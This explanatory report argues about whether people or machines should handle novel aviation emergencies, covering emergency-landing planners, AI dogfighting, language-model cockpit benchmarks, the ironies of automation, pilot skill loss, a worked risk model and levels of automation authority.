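People have also handled novel situations without such preparation. In November 2003, a missile destroyed the hydraulics of a DHL cargo jet near Baghdad, and the three-man crew landed the plane using only engine thrust. Defense Daily reported that the attack renewed interest in NASA's system.

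### Finding a runway for US Airways 1549

The MD-11 software dealt with an accident that its developers had already studied. A program written before the emergency is a better test of a machine's flexibility. *Emergency Landing Automation Aids* (Atkins, 2010) describes such a program, whose code dated from 2004 and 2005. Atkins changed only the figures for the A320's glide before running it on data from US Airways 1549.

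The program finds the runways within gliding range and ranks them by factors such as length, width and wind. It then calculates a Dubins path to the best one. A Dubins path is the shortest route between two positions, with a given heading at each, for a vehicle with a minimum turning radius. If the aircraft would run out of height on the way, the program tries the next runway. The whole calculation took less than a second on an ordinary computer with a single processor core.

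Much of the difficulty lies in the turn. A gliding aircraft that banks more steeply loses more height for each foot it travels, but it turns in a smaller circle. From Paul and colleagues' figures for an A320, reversing course takes about 2,390 feet of height at a 20-degree bank, 1,640 feet at 30 degrees and 1,160 feet at 45 degrees. US Airways 1549 never got higher than about 3,350 feet, so reversing course at a 20-degree bank would have used most of its height.

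Paul and colleagues also ran their own planner on the flight. Both studies used the same recorded positions, four seconds apart, so the results can be compared. The times below are counted from when the captain said "birds".

| Seconds after "birds" | LaGuardia runway chosen by Atkins's planner | LaGuardia runways reachable according to Paul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31 | 13 and 22 |
| 24 | 13 | 13 and 22 |
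| 28 | 22 | 13 |
| 32 | None | None |

According to both planners, the chance to return ended about half a minute after the captain saw the birds, but their choices of runway differ. At 20 seconds, Atkins's planner picks a runway that the other planner found unreachable even 16 seconds earlier. At 28 seconds, each planner finds only one usable runway, and it is not the same one.

The reason is that the two teams made different assumptions. Atkins assumed a bank of 35 degrees and a glide of about 15 feet forward for each foot of height. Paul and colleagues allowed banks of up to 45 degrees, assumed a glide of 17.25 feet, and used starting heights 230 to 280 feet greater. When they assumed a glide of 19 feet, the last chance to return came at 36 seconds. Both programs calculated quickly enough, but a small error in the description of the aircraft could have sent it to the wrong runway.

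A planner might still have helped. The captain radioed that they were turning back to LaGuardia 22 seconds after seeing the birds, and ruled out runway 13 about 38 seconds later. A display could have shown sooner that no runway was within reach. The planner would first have needed to establish that the thrust was gone. Atkins assumed no thrust at all, although the engines were still producing a little.

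Neither planner would have proposed landing in the river. Atkins's program has no information about terrain or water, so it can't help further when it finds no runway. Its designers planned for one kind of solution, gliding to a runway, and within that limit it solved a problem for which Airbus had no checklist.

Damage can change how an aircraft flies, which makes it harder to plan for. In 2010, NASA tested a planner for damaged aircraft in a simulator with five crews of airline pilots. *The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment* (Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues, 2011) reports that the planner ranked possible runways in under six seconds, taking account of weather, the damage and danger to people on the ground. In a few of the hardest cases, crews needed more than 20 minutes to choose a runway with a simple list of airports, but only four or five minutes with the planner. In mild weather,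 the planner made no measurable difference.

The planner's choices were sometimes better than the pilots'. Several crews chose a 13,000-foot runway at Colorado Springs, despite blowing snow and a strong crosswind, and nearly all of them crashed. Crews that took the planner's first choice, a 7,000-foot runway with good visibility and a headwind, generally landed safely. However, pilots considered rough terrain near the approach, which the planner did not account for. The sample was small, and crews became familiar with the scenarios. The experiment is still one of the few that compare human and machine judgement in the same emergency, and people did not consistently do better.

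The researchers also gave the planner a complete description of what the damaged aircraft could do, which a real planner might lack. Meuleau and colleagues call this their biggest assumption. After arbitrary damage, a person or system would have to find the aircraft's limits by trying manoeuvres, any of which might cause a loss of control. In their simulator, an adaptive controller did part of this work by learning how the damaged aircraft responded, and it also kept the aircraft stable. But in an earlier study, such a controller had hidden the danger so well that pilots slowed down too much, reached the limit of control without warning and crashed.

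Planners of this general type are now used outside laboratories. Garmin's Autoland, for example, can choose an airport and land certain small aircraft if the pilot cannot.

### An AI in a dogfight

All these programs search for the kinds of solutions their designers had in mind. Trial-and-error learning can produce tactics nobody planned. In August 2020, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held a contest of simulated dogfights (close-range combat between fighter aircraft). A program from Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland, defeated seven other companies' programs and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

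The program often attacked head-on with its gun. Human pilots avoid this because their training rules forbid them to pass within 500 feet of each other. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the rule prevents accidents and keeps pilots from flying into the wreckage of an aircraft they have just destroyed. The program had no such rule, though its simulated F-16 could not turn harder than a real one.

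If the head-on attacks were new to the program and effective, they were creative in the sense the second premise requires. But they were effective in a simulation, where they were less risky than they would be in the air. Aviation Today (2020) reports that the program also received perfect information about both aircraft, which no pilot has in combat. The program had trained for this kind of fight, whereas the pilot was unfamiliar with the program's style. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* adds that the pilot tried to learn the program's methods and survived longer in each round. In that respect, it was the pilot who adapted to a novel situation.

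DARPA's programme manager said at the time that even a perfect system would take about ten years to reach an operational fighter. Experimental flights came much sooner, in December 2022, when AI programs began flying the X-62A, a modified F-16. In September 2023 the X-62A flew practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the safety pilots on board the X-62A had not needed to take over during these fights, but it did not say who had won.

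The flights showed that software trained mainly in simulation could control a real aircraft in a fast-changing fight. However, the teams had to change more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights.

### General-purpose AI

Dogfighting programs can do little else. The strongest evidence that machines can deal with unfamiliar problems comes from general-purpose models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and other data. The ARC-AGI-3 test measures this ability with small interactive games that have no instructions, so the player has to experiment to discover the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026), which introduced the test, reports that people could solve every game, while the leading models at the time scored under 1%.

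Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup by November, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

These results are strong evidence that machines can do more than apply prepared answers. Developers may have trained their models on similar puzzles, which would make the games less novel than they appear, but the models still have to work out each unfamiliar game themselves. The 30-point gap between Astra's two scores also shows that a model's ability to handle new problems depends partly on the software around it.

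Flight emergencies have been harder for language models, even when a handbook contains the answer. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 73 emergency tasks in simulated cockpits of two small aircraft, a Cessna 172S and a twin-engine Piper. The tasks included engine failures, fires and landing gear that would not extend. The model read instruments and operated switches while a person was assumed to be flying the aircraft. The researchers did not provide the emergency procedures, so the model had to rely on its own knowledge.

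A run counted as a success only if the model reached every goal without breaking a safety rule. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6% of runs. Each model tried every task three times, and GPT-5.6-sol succeeded all three times on only 53.4% of the tasks. In most failures across the 12 models, the model achieved the most important results but did not complete the procedure. Models often left out a step they had completed in another run of the same task.

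Some errors came from reasoning that was plausible but wrong for the aircraft. While restoring power after an electrical fire, one model left the standby battery off because "it was part of the electrical fire procedure", although the handbook required the battery to be back on by then. Another model dismissed an active fire warning as left over from a fire that was already out. On tasks where several models made the same kind of mistake, even GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in only 40% of runs, compared with 80% on tasks that weaker models had found about equally hard. General knowledge helps a model in new situations, but it can also lead the model to disregard the details of a particular machine.

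The main results include no human pilots, so they do not show whether people working from memory would do better. The test also predates Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. All the emergencies had written procedures, so the test measures reliability more than the ability to handle novel situations, though a model that sometimes skips a known step would be risky in a cockpit however inventive it was.

Language models have also been weak at predicting an aircraft's motion. *PilotBench* (2026) tested 41 of them on flight paths and found that errors were smallest in cruise, when little changes, and largest in the climb. It recommends letting language models interpret what people want while specialised software handles the physics. This could combine a general model's flexibility with the speed of a planner like Atkins's.

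### Time, senses and controls

Success at unfamiliar puzzles may not carry over to flying, because an aircraft keeps moving while a model works. ARC-AGI-3 waits for the player's next move. In AeroCopilotBench, the cockpit changes only when the model operates a control, so slow reasoning has no penalty. GPT-5.6-sol averaged about 51 tool calls per run, including instrument checks and control settings. That might be acceptable in an emergency that lasts as long as United 232's did, but the crew of US Airways 1549 had about half a minute to turn back.

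Mistakes can also accumulate in a long exchange. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tests AI agents acting as air traffic controllers for this problem by running the same radio conversation twice, once with the model's own earlier replies in the record and once with the real controller's. The comparison distinguishes a model that cannot answer even a single call from one that answers well until its earlier errors lead to new ones.

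Machines also depend on installed sensors. Cameras and vibration sensors could give a machine the information that the crews of Southwest 1380 and Air France 66 got by feeling the controls or looking through a window, and perhaps more. But designers have to decide where to put these sensors before anyone knows what will break, while a person can walk to a different window to look for damage.

A machine also needs working connections to whatever it has to control. NASA could add thrust control to the MD-11 through software because computers already controlled its engines. On Qantas 32, broken wires prevented the crew from shutting down the runaway engine, and they would have prevented a computer from doing so too. Engineers can reduce these equipment limits without making the machine more intelligent.

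### Proving reliability for rare events

One success refutes the claim that a machine cannot do something, but showing that the machine is reliable takes many more. Three successful landings out of three, with no other evidence, rule out success rates below about 37% at 95% confidence. Showing a success rate of at least 99.9% would take about 3,000 successes in a row. NASA's engineers also had simulations and an understanding of the physics to support their three landings, but one simulation got the change in speed backwards.

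Regulators generally want failures that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take some three billion hours without such a failure, or about 40 years of the world's present jet traffic. Engineers instead analyse how a system can fail, and check that its software does what the specification requires. This works well when someone can specify the right response, which by definition nobody has done for a novel situation. Meuleau and colleagues met this problem with their planner. Although its job is fairly narrow, they could not see how to verify that its recommendations would be the best in all cases.

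Simulations can supply thousands of emergencies, but only ones that people have designed or that programs have generated from models people built. These emergencies cannot be a fair sample of the events that everyone has overlooked. An average score can also hide the errors that matter most. For this reason, *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026) labels radio messages by the risk of the actions they concern, rather than counting every misunderstanding equally.

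No pilot could meet this standard of proof either. Regulators license pilots after testing them on some known emergencies, and trust their general abilities to handle others. Nobody has measured how often those abilities are enough when all preparation fails.

There is still a reason to hold software to a higher standard than pilots. Pilots differ from one another, so one crew's misjudgment of a strange failure is weak evidence of what the next crew would do. Thousands of aircraft may carry identical software, however, and a flaw that one rare situation exposes would be present in all of them. Engineers can correct every copy once they have found the flaw, but that would be too late for the first aircraft affected.

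The second premise is therefore weaker than it sounds. People have had some remarkable successes and some failures in situations nobody prepared for, while machines in airline service have hardly any record in such situations. Researchers could compare the two directly by putting crews and current AI systems through the same unfamiliar failures in a simulator, using each failure only once and giving both the same information and time to act.

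## Why giving each task to the better performer is not enough

Even if machines calculate better and people cope better with situations nobody prepared for, it doesn't follow that people should keep the functions where surprises occur. That conclusion depends on two more assumptions, that each function should go to whichever performs it better and that designers can tell in advance which functions will involve surprises.

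Designers still rely on the comparison rule, which sounds like common sense. According to *Function Allocation for Humans and Automation in the Context of Team Dynamics*, an Idaho National Laboratory article, most methods of function allocation start by comparing the capabilities of people and machines, and consider cost, regulations and workers' health only afterwards. Critics have attacked the rule since the 1960s, mostly without disputing the strengths the Fitts list assigns to people and machines.

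### Jordan's objection to comparing at all

Nehemiah Jordan wrote in 1963 that the facts in every version of the list were correct. As de Winter and Dodou recount, he objected to comparing people with machines. To compare a pilot with a machine, an engineer has to describe the pilot in a machine's terms, such as reaction time and error rate. Jordan argued that once a person can be compared to a machine in this way, "we do not really need him any more", because a machine can replace him. He thought of people and machines as complementary. For example, a weather radar can measure rain far ahead, but the captain has to judge whether a sick passenger justifies a rougher, shorter route.

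By 1962, Fitts had come to a similar conclusion and called his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". He reasoned that anyone who understood how a person performs a function could write a mathematical model of it, and then presumably build a machine that did it at least as well. If nobody could build the machine, that only showed how much psychologists had left to learn. On this view, the human half of the list contains the functions psychologists cannot yet explain, and it gets shorter as they explain more.

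De Winter and Dodou reply that the 1951 report credited people with abilities, such as inductive reasoning, that nobody could describe mechanically. That was a fair answer in 1951, but it justifies the human half of the list only as long as engineers need to describe an ability in order to automate it. With machine learning they often don't, because a program can learn a skill from examples even if nobody can describe it.

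But Jordan's objection does not refute the rule. Either a pilot or an autopilot can hold an aircraft at 35,000 feet, so we can compare them, and somebody has to choose which one will do it. As de Winter and Dodou point out, calling them complementary does not settle that choice.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist mainly concerned with industrial plants, raised a more damaging objection in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers often automate because they consider the operator unreliable, yet leave that same operator every task they cannot work out how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody planned as a job.

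The operator usually ends up watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both. An experienced operator can raise a temperature with a few well-timed adjustments, and it settles smoothly at its new value. Someone out of practice keeps overshooting while correcting, and then can't easily tell whether the plant or the corrections are causing the problem. Something has probably gone wrong by the time an operator has to take over, so the job requires more skill than usual from someone who has had less practice.

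The operator also needs to know what has been happening. People who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act at once after hours of automatic control has had no such preparation and must decide with very little information.

Watching the machine is no easier, because attention soon fades when little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. Managers can make operators keep a written log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

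Even an attentive person may be unable to judge what the computer is doing. A company installs the computer because it decides faster than a person and considers more information, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to overrule them. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task". In aviation it is often not impossible, because a pilot who cannot retrace a computer's calculation can still see that the aircraft is heading for a hill. But a pilot who judges only by results may notice an error late.

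These ironies undermine the comparison rule because a comparison measures people who are still doing the work. Once a machine has done it for five years, the person standing by no longer has the same skills that were measured. Bainbridge suspected that the first automated plants relied on skills operators had learned from manual control, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills.

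She suggested several remedies. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise in simulators. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until the fault is beyond control. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general strategies for solving problems. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down, though an aircraft cannot do this in flight.

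This practice costs money, and operators of the best automation need the most practice because they rarely have anything to do. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend Bainbridge's idea to the usual remedies, such as training and procedures, which can also worsen the problem they were meant to reduce. Bainbridge had already noticed one such case, in which companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to use their own intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

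Automation doesn't always make people think less, though. In a study Bainbridge cites, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The researchers suggested that the autopilot freed the pilots to think in an emergency. The autopilot helped the Qantas 32 crew in the same way.

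### Which skills pilots lose

Fitts and colleagues warned in 1951 that a pilot who relied too much on an autopilot might lose some skill in manual control. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) found that pilots' hand-flying skills had survived rather well and that their thinking skills were the greater worry.

In a simulator study, 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, each flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (the climb away from an abandoned landing) with different amounts of automation. Only two of them ever practised flying without either the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make. Yet most of the 16 still scanned the instruments and handled the controls competently, and the few who drifted off the approach path noticed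 quickly and climbed away.

The researchers then had the pilots navigate by ground radio beacons instead of the flight management computer. All 16 had trained thoroughly in this at the start of their careers, but none had practised it lately. They missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. When they flew arrivals by hand along a route already in the computer, their altitude errors averaged less than 1,000 feet. The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings and then made instruments fail. The pilots had more frequent and more serious trouble keeping track of their position, deciding what to do next and recognising failures than handling the aircraft.

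About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% of the time when they flew by hand without a flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more while using automation tended to do worse on the thinking tasks.

Casner's team tested each pilot only once, so the study cannot show that anyone had declined. They describe an older experiment, reported in 1971, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots had largely kept their hand skills, but their memory for procedures and other thinking skills had deteriorated significantly. However, those pilots had stopped flying altogether, while an airline pilot using automation can still follow what it does.

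If the pattern holds, it is a problem for any plan to keep people in reserve for novel situations. In such a situation, a pilot has to work out where the aircraft is, which instruments to believe and what to do next, and these appear to be the skills that need the most practice. The aviation industry has begun to respond. Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, mentioned in a talk that the FAA has issued a safety alert encouraging pilots to fly more themselves (Aerospace America, 2026).

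When dividing tasks between people and machines, designers could consider how much skill people will retain as well as how well the system performs today. Trifonov and Levit (2026) propose this for education in *The generative paradox*. In one field experiment they cite, unrestricted access to AI improved students' mathematics while they had it but left them worse at working alone afterwards. A tutoring program with safeguards that teachers helped design largely prevented this loss. Flying is a different skill, but the experiment suggests that the kind of help a machine gives matters as much as the amount.

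### The substitution objection

Bainbridge accepted that people and machines each have strengths and showed how dividing tasks between them erodes the human ones. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), Dekker and Woods (2002) reject the idea of fixed strengths altogether. They argue that designers cannot replace a person with a machine and leave everything else unchanged, because automation changes the work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. Dekker later wrote that using a computer's strength creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones, rather than simply cancelling a human weakness.

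Pilots can do worse with a machine's help than without it, as one result in Casner's experiment suggests. The pilots flew missed approaches by hand, both with and without a flight director and an autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically. They strayed more than 10 knots from their assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions with the aids and on only 2 of 32 without. The sample is small, but splitting control between a pilot and a computer does add a task. Raising or lowering the nose changes an aircraft's speed, so a pilot who controls the nose while a computer controls the engines has to anticipate what the computer will do, which isn't necessary when either of them controls both.

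Giving a pilot's task to a machine also brings in the people who designed the machine. In *On the Transition and Migration of Flight Functions in the Airspace System*, the NASA researchers Morris and Young expect that if automation eventually takes control of air transport, almost all operational risk will move to designers, especially those who check the designs. Even if the machine is consistent, applying the comparison rule in practice means comparing a fallible pilot who is present with engineers who had to imagine the flight years earlier.

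Dekker and Woods would replace the question of function allocation, or which tasks go to people and which to machines, with "How do we make them get along together?" Critics found this too vague to guide design. De Winter and Dodou cite Gavan Lintern, who argued that people who abandon function allocation cannot expect engineers to listen to them.

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) have since offered more concrete advice in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, which distills fourteen rules of thumb from 120 articles. They recommend, for instance, that displays put each reading in the context of past and expected values, so that a person can see trouble developing. The rules don't determine whether the pilot or the computer should move the throttles. Twenty-one practitioners tried versions of the rules on real designs and commented on them. This tested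 whether designers can use the rules, but not whether the resulting systems are safer.

### How much of the rule survives

De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list as a scientific theory. They judge it by six criteria, including plausibility, simplicity and fit with observed data, and conclude that it is an adequate approximation. They think it captures the most important regularity of automation, which is that designers automate a function if a machine outperforms people at it and generally don't otherwise. More detailed models include workload, trust or changing conditions, but each applies to a narrower range of cases. De Winter and Dodou think critics have been unfair to the 1951 report, since it already contained warnings about lost skills and about people who merely monitor machines.

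This is a good defence of the list as a description, but the third premise is a recommendation. A theory can correctly predict what engineers automate even if they automate the wrong things. The list may also predict well partly because engineers have been learning it for decades. De Winter and Dodou themselves write that the list, seen as a theory, is meant to explain decisions already made, "not to be used to guide engineering decisions".

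Anyone who assigns each task to the better performer needs the measurements that Fitts and colleagues called for in 1951. Jamieson and Skraaning note that nearly 35 years later, Price still found in a review that function allocation methods were hard to apply, partly because they assumed data on human performance that might not exist. For situations nobody prepared for, there are hardly any such data on either people or machines.

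Giving each task to the better performer works best where a machine's advantage is large and its failures are slow and harmless. Calculating departure slots is a good example. If the software fails, flow managers can keep aircraft safely on the ground, so it matters little that nobody could calculate thousands of slots by hand.

For other functions, Feigh and Pritchett (2014) offer a fuller test in *Requirements for effective function allocation*. They set out five requirements that any sound allocation should meet, rather than looking for the best one.

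1. Each person or machine can perform every function it receives.
2. Each can perform all its functions together, even at the busiest moment.
3. The division does not create more coordination than the team can manage.
4. The division suits the pace of the work and the way its parts affect one another.
5. Designers choose the division deliberately and early, before they build the equipment.

The comparison rule considers only how well a person or machine performs each function separately. A crew can easily enter a new route into the flight management computer, talk to a controller or find a chart. When a controller changes the route at short notice, they may have to do all three at once, and the computer that reduced their workload in cruise then increases it. Feigh and Pritchett warn that many such problems appear only in detailed simulations or in service. By then, designers may have spent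 too much on the equipment to change who does what, so they try to compensate with training and procedures.

### Novelty can strike any function

The fourth premise, that designers can tell in advance which functions will meet novel situations, is weaker than the comparison rule. The failure on United 232 disrupted some of the most routine work on an airliner, holding the wings level and the nose steady. Cummings uses this kind of flying as an example of work where automation easily outperforms people, because uncertainty is low and the sensors are reliable. Those conditions can disappear within moments, as they did on Air France 447.

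On the ground, the crew of Qantas 32 could not switch off an engine. In New York, a backhoe cut the power to a control facility. A designer who ranked functions by how exposed they were to surprises would have put engine shutdown and power supply near the bottom.

Novel events also create tasks that nobody anticipated. Someone on United 232 had to steer with the engines, and someone in Singapore had to flood an engine with foam. Designers could not have assigned either task to people or machines because they did not know it would be needed.

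The premise is still true in a weaker form, because surprises arise more often in some functions than in others. Separating traffic around thunderstorms surely involves more of them than calculating slots does. Cummings recommends considering the degree of uncertainty when allocating work, and the National Research Council panel gave similar advice in 1998. This difference is a good reason to put people where uncertainty is greatest, but it does not make the remaining functions safe to leave unattended.

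If designers cannot reserve the right functions for people in advance, they have to rely on someone to recognise a novel situation as it happens and take over in time. The machine may give no warning, since most automated systems cannot detect when they are reaching their limits, as Pritchett complained in her 2026 talk. The person has the impossible task that Bainbridge described. So the argument for human flexibility depends less on how inventive people are than on how often they take over successfully.

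### A worked comparison of risk

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the takeover. Suppose a novel event occurs on 1 flight in 10,000. A human pilot fails on 1 routine flight in 100,000 and in 20% of novel events. A machine fails on 1 routine flight in 1,000,000, but in 90% of novel events. These failure rates are much higher than those of real airlines, and nobody knows the true rates for novel events.

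If p is the share of flights with a novel event, r the failure rate on routine flights and n the failure rate on novel events, then

Risk per flight = (1 − p) × r + p × n

The human has about 3.0 failures in 100,000 flights (0.9999 × 0.00001 + 0.0001 × 0.20), and the machine has about 9.1 (0.9999 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.90). The machine therefore fails about three times as often overall, even though its failure rate is a tenth of the human's on 9,999 out of 10,000 flights.

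The comparison rule does not clearly settle the choice here, because "better" could mean better on a typical flight or better on average over all flights. The obvious solution is to use the machine on routine flights and the human in novel events. Dividing the work this way is attractive because, with a perfect switch between the two, the risk would be only 2.1 in 100,000 (0.1 from routine flights and 2.0 from novel events).

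Real supervisors are not perfect switches. Let s be the share of the machine's failures on novel events that a supervisor rescues, and assume for now that the supervisor makes no difference on routine flights. In failures per 100,000 flights, the supervised machine is safer than the human alone if

0.1 + 9.0 × (1 − s) < 3.0

which means that s must be more than about 68%. A supervisor who rescues 80% brings the risk down to 1.9. One who rescues half leaves it at 4.6, which is better than the machine alone but worse than the human alone. Such a result would not be strange. Trifonov and Levit cite research showing that combinations of people and AI do not consistently outperform the stronger of the two.

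A pilot who handles 80% of novel events could rescue less than 80% of the machine's failures if the machine copes only with events the pilot would also have coped with. Out of 100 novel events, the pilot could handle 80 and the machine 10 of those 80. The pilot could then rescue at most 70 of the machine's 90 failures, or 78%. If late warnings, distraction and lost practice lower that rate by more than about ten percentage points, it falls below 68% and the supervised machine is the worse choice.

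To rescue a failure, the supervisor also has to notice the problem, take over in time and then respond well. If each step succeeds 90% of the time when the previous one has, the supervisor rescues 73% of the failures, which is enough. At 85% per step, the supervisor rescues only 61%, too few.

The table changes one assumption at a time. Its last column gives the share of the machine's failures on novel events that a supervisor must rescue for the supervised machine to beat the human alone.

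| Assumption | Human alone, failures per 100,000 flights | Machine alone, failures per 100,000 flights | Rescues needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 3.0 | 9.1 | 68% |
| Novel events on 1 flight in 1,000 | 21.0 | 90.1 | 77% |
| Novel events on 1 flight in 100,000 | 1.2 | 1.0 | None |
| Machine fails on 50% of novel events | 3.0 | 5.1 | 42% |
| Machine fails on 25% of novel events | 3.0 | 2.6 | None |
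| Human fails on 50% of novel events | 6.0 | 9.1 | 34% |
| Human fails on 1 routine flight in 1,000,000 | 2.1 | 9.1 | 78% |

The frequency of novel events matters most for the choice between a human alone and a machine alone. With the other numbers unchanged, the machine is safer if novel events occur on fewer than about 1 flight in 78,000. Each time engineers and regulators turn a novel event into a familiar one, as they did after Sioux City and the Hudson, they strengthen the case for the machine, provided they prepare it for that event.

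The machine can also be worse than people at handling novel events and still be safer overall. In the row where it fails on 25% of them, people fail on 20%, but the machine more than makes up the difference on routine flights. At the original frequency, it is safer overall as long as it fails on fewer than 29% of novel events. So people could still be the wrong choice even if the second premise is true.

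The calculation has so far ignored the harm supervisors can do. Suppose they take over needlessly on 1 routine flight in 1,000, and 1 in 100 of those takeovers ends in failure. That adds 1.0 failure per 100,000 flights, so the supervisor must now rescue 79% of the machine's failures on novel events. The most a supervisor could rescue was 78% in the example where the machine handles only events that the pilot could also have handled.

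Reversing the roles avoids the takeover problem. Fitts and colleagues preferred machines that check people, and the same numbers show why. If a human flies and a machine catches half of the human's failures on routine flights, the risk falls from 3.0 to 2.5. If the machine catches 90%, the risk falls to 2.1, as low as with the perfect switch. The machine doesn't have to meet a minimum catch rate, because the person is already flying and has stayed in practice when the novel event occurs.

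A machine may interfere in a situation its designers did not foresee, as the ground warnings did on US Airways 1549. A machine that catches half the routine failures does more harm than good if it prevents the pilot from handling more than about 1 in 16 of the novel events that the pilot would otherwise have handled. The pilot therefore needs a quick way to silence or overrule it.

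## What it means for a person to keep control

"Control" can mean performing a task, supervising it, having authority over it or being accountable for it. When the autopilot holds an aircraft at 35,000 feet, the machine performs the task. The pilots supervise the machine and have authority over it, because they can switch it off. If the aircraft strays from its altitude, the captain is accountable, and perhaps the airline and the manufacturer are too.

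The same person does not always have supervision, authority and responsibility. An engineer on the ground may watch a flight's data live without being able to change anything. A captain asleep in the crew rest area on a long flight is not supervising it but still has authority over it. The captain also remains responsible, since the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for aviation, make the pilot in command responsible "whether manipulating the controls or not".

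A designer could leave a person formally in charge and still take away the information, time or skill they need to change what happens.

### Levels and stages of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, proposed a ten-level scale for dividing decisions between a person and a computer. A later version appears in the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a report on air traffic control:

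1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts and then always informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts and decides for itself whether to inform the person.
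10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

At level 5 the computer waits for the person's approval, but at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the decision in time. A ten-second veto period is little help to a pilot who needs thirty seconds to understand the situation. From level 7 upwards, the person cannot stop the decision.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a job into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a single number cannot describe the automation of a system that does some parts of a job alone and leaves others to people.

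When the collision avoidance system TCAS II issues an instruction, the pilot usually flies it by hand. Airbus also offers a version in which the autopilot flies it.

| Stage | Work to be done | Usual TCAS II | TCAS II linked to the autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Find nearby aircraft | Machine, with pilots also looking out | Machine, with pilots also looking out |
| Analysis | Estimate how soon they will be closest | Machine | Machine |
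| Decision | Choose whether to climb or descend | Machine | Machine |
| Action | Change the vertical speed | Pilot | Autopilot, unless the pilot disconnects it |

The usual system looks like level 4 on the ten-level scale, because the computer suggests one option and cannot carry it out. But pilots must follow the instruction unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The scale describes what the equipment allows, and a rule can remove authority that the equipment leaves with the pilot. If the system is linked to the autopilot, the autopilot performs the manoeuvre, but this hardly changes who decides on it.

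A person may make every decision and still depend on a machine for the information behind it. The crew of Tuninter 1153 had full authority over their aircraft, but their fuel gauges were wrong. Parasuraman and his co-authors advised designers to judge the automation of each stage first by its effects on people, including their workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

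### How regulators classify automation

The European regulator EASA built on the four stages in a 2024 concept paper that sorts AI systems by how much authority they leave to the person using them. The paper defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The table also includes a level 0 from EASA's paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators (EASA, 2026).

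| Level | What the AI does | The person's authority | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Not affected | Nothing in particular |
| 1A | Presents, combines or predicts information | Full | Make the decisions |
| 1B | Suggests options, such as a radio frequency | Full | Choose among the options |
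| 2A | Decides and acts under direction, as in an automatic landing | Full | Check every decision and intervene in every action |
| 2B | Shares tasks and decisions, as a "virtual co-pilot" might | Partial | Follow what is happening and intervene in every action |
| 3A | Acts with little oversight, as in a fleet of drones with one supervisor | Limited | Override the system when an alert shows that safety requires it |
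| 3B | Acts with no person involved | None | Nothing |

A system's level depends on the most it can do, so an assistant that mostly advises but sometimes acts by itself has a higher level than one that only advises. The level stays the same throughout a flight, even if the pilot uses only the simpler functions.

Level 2A requires the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge called impossible. EASA acknowledges the difficulty in its conference paper, warning that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It advises authorities to ask whether people can realistically do what is expected of them when things go wrong.

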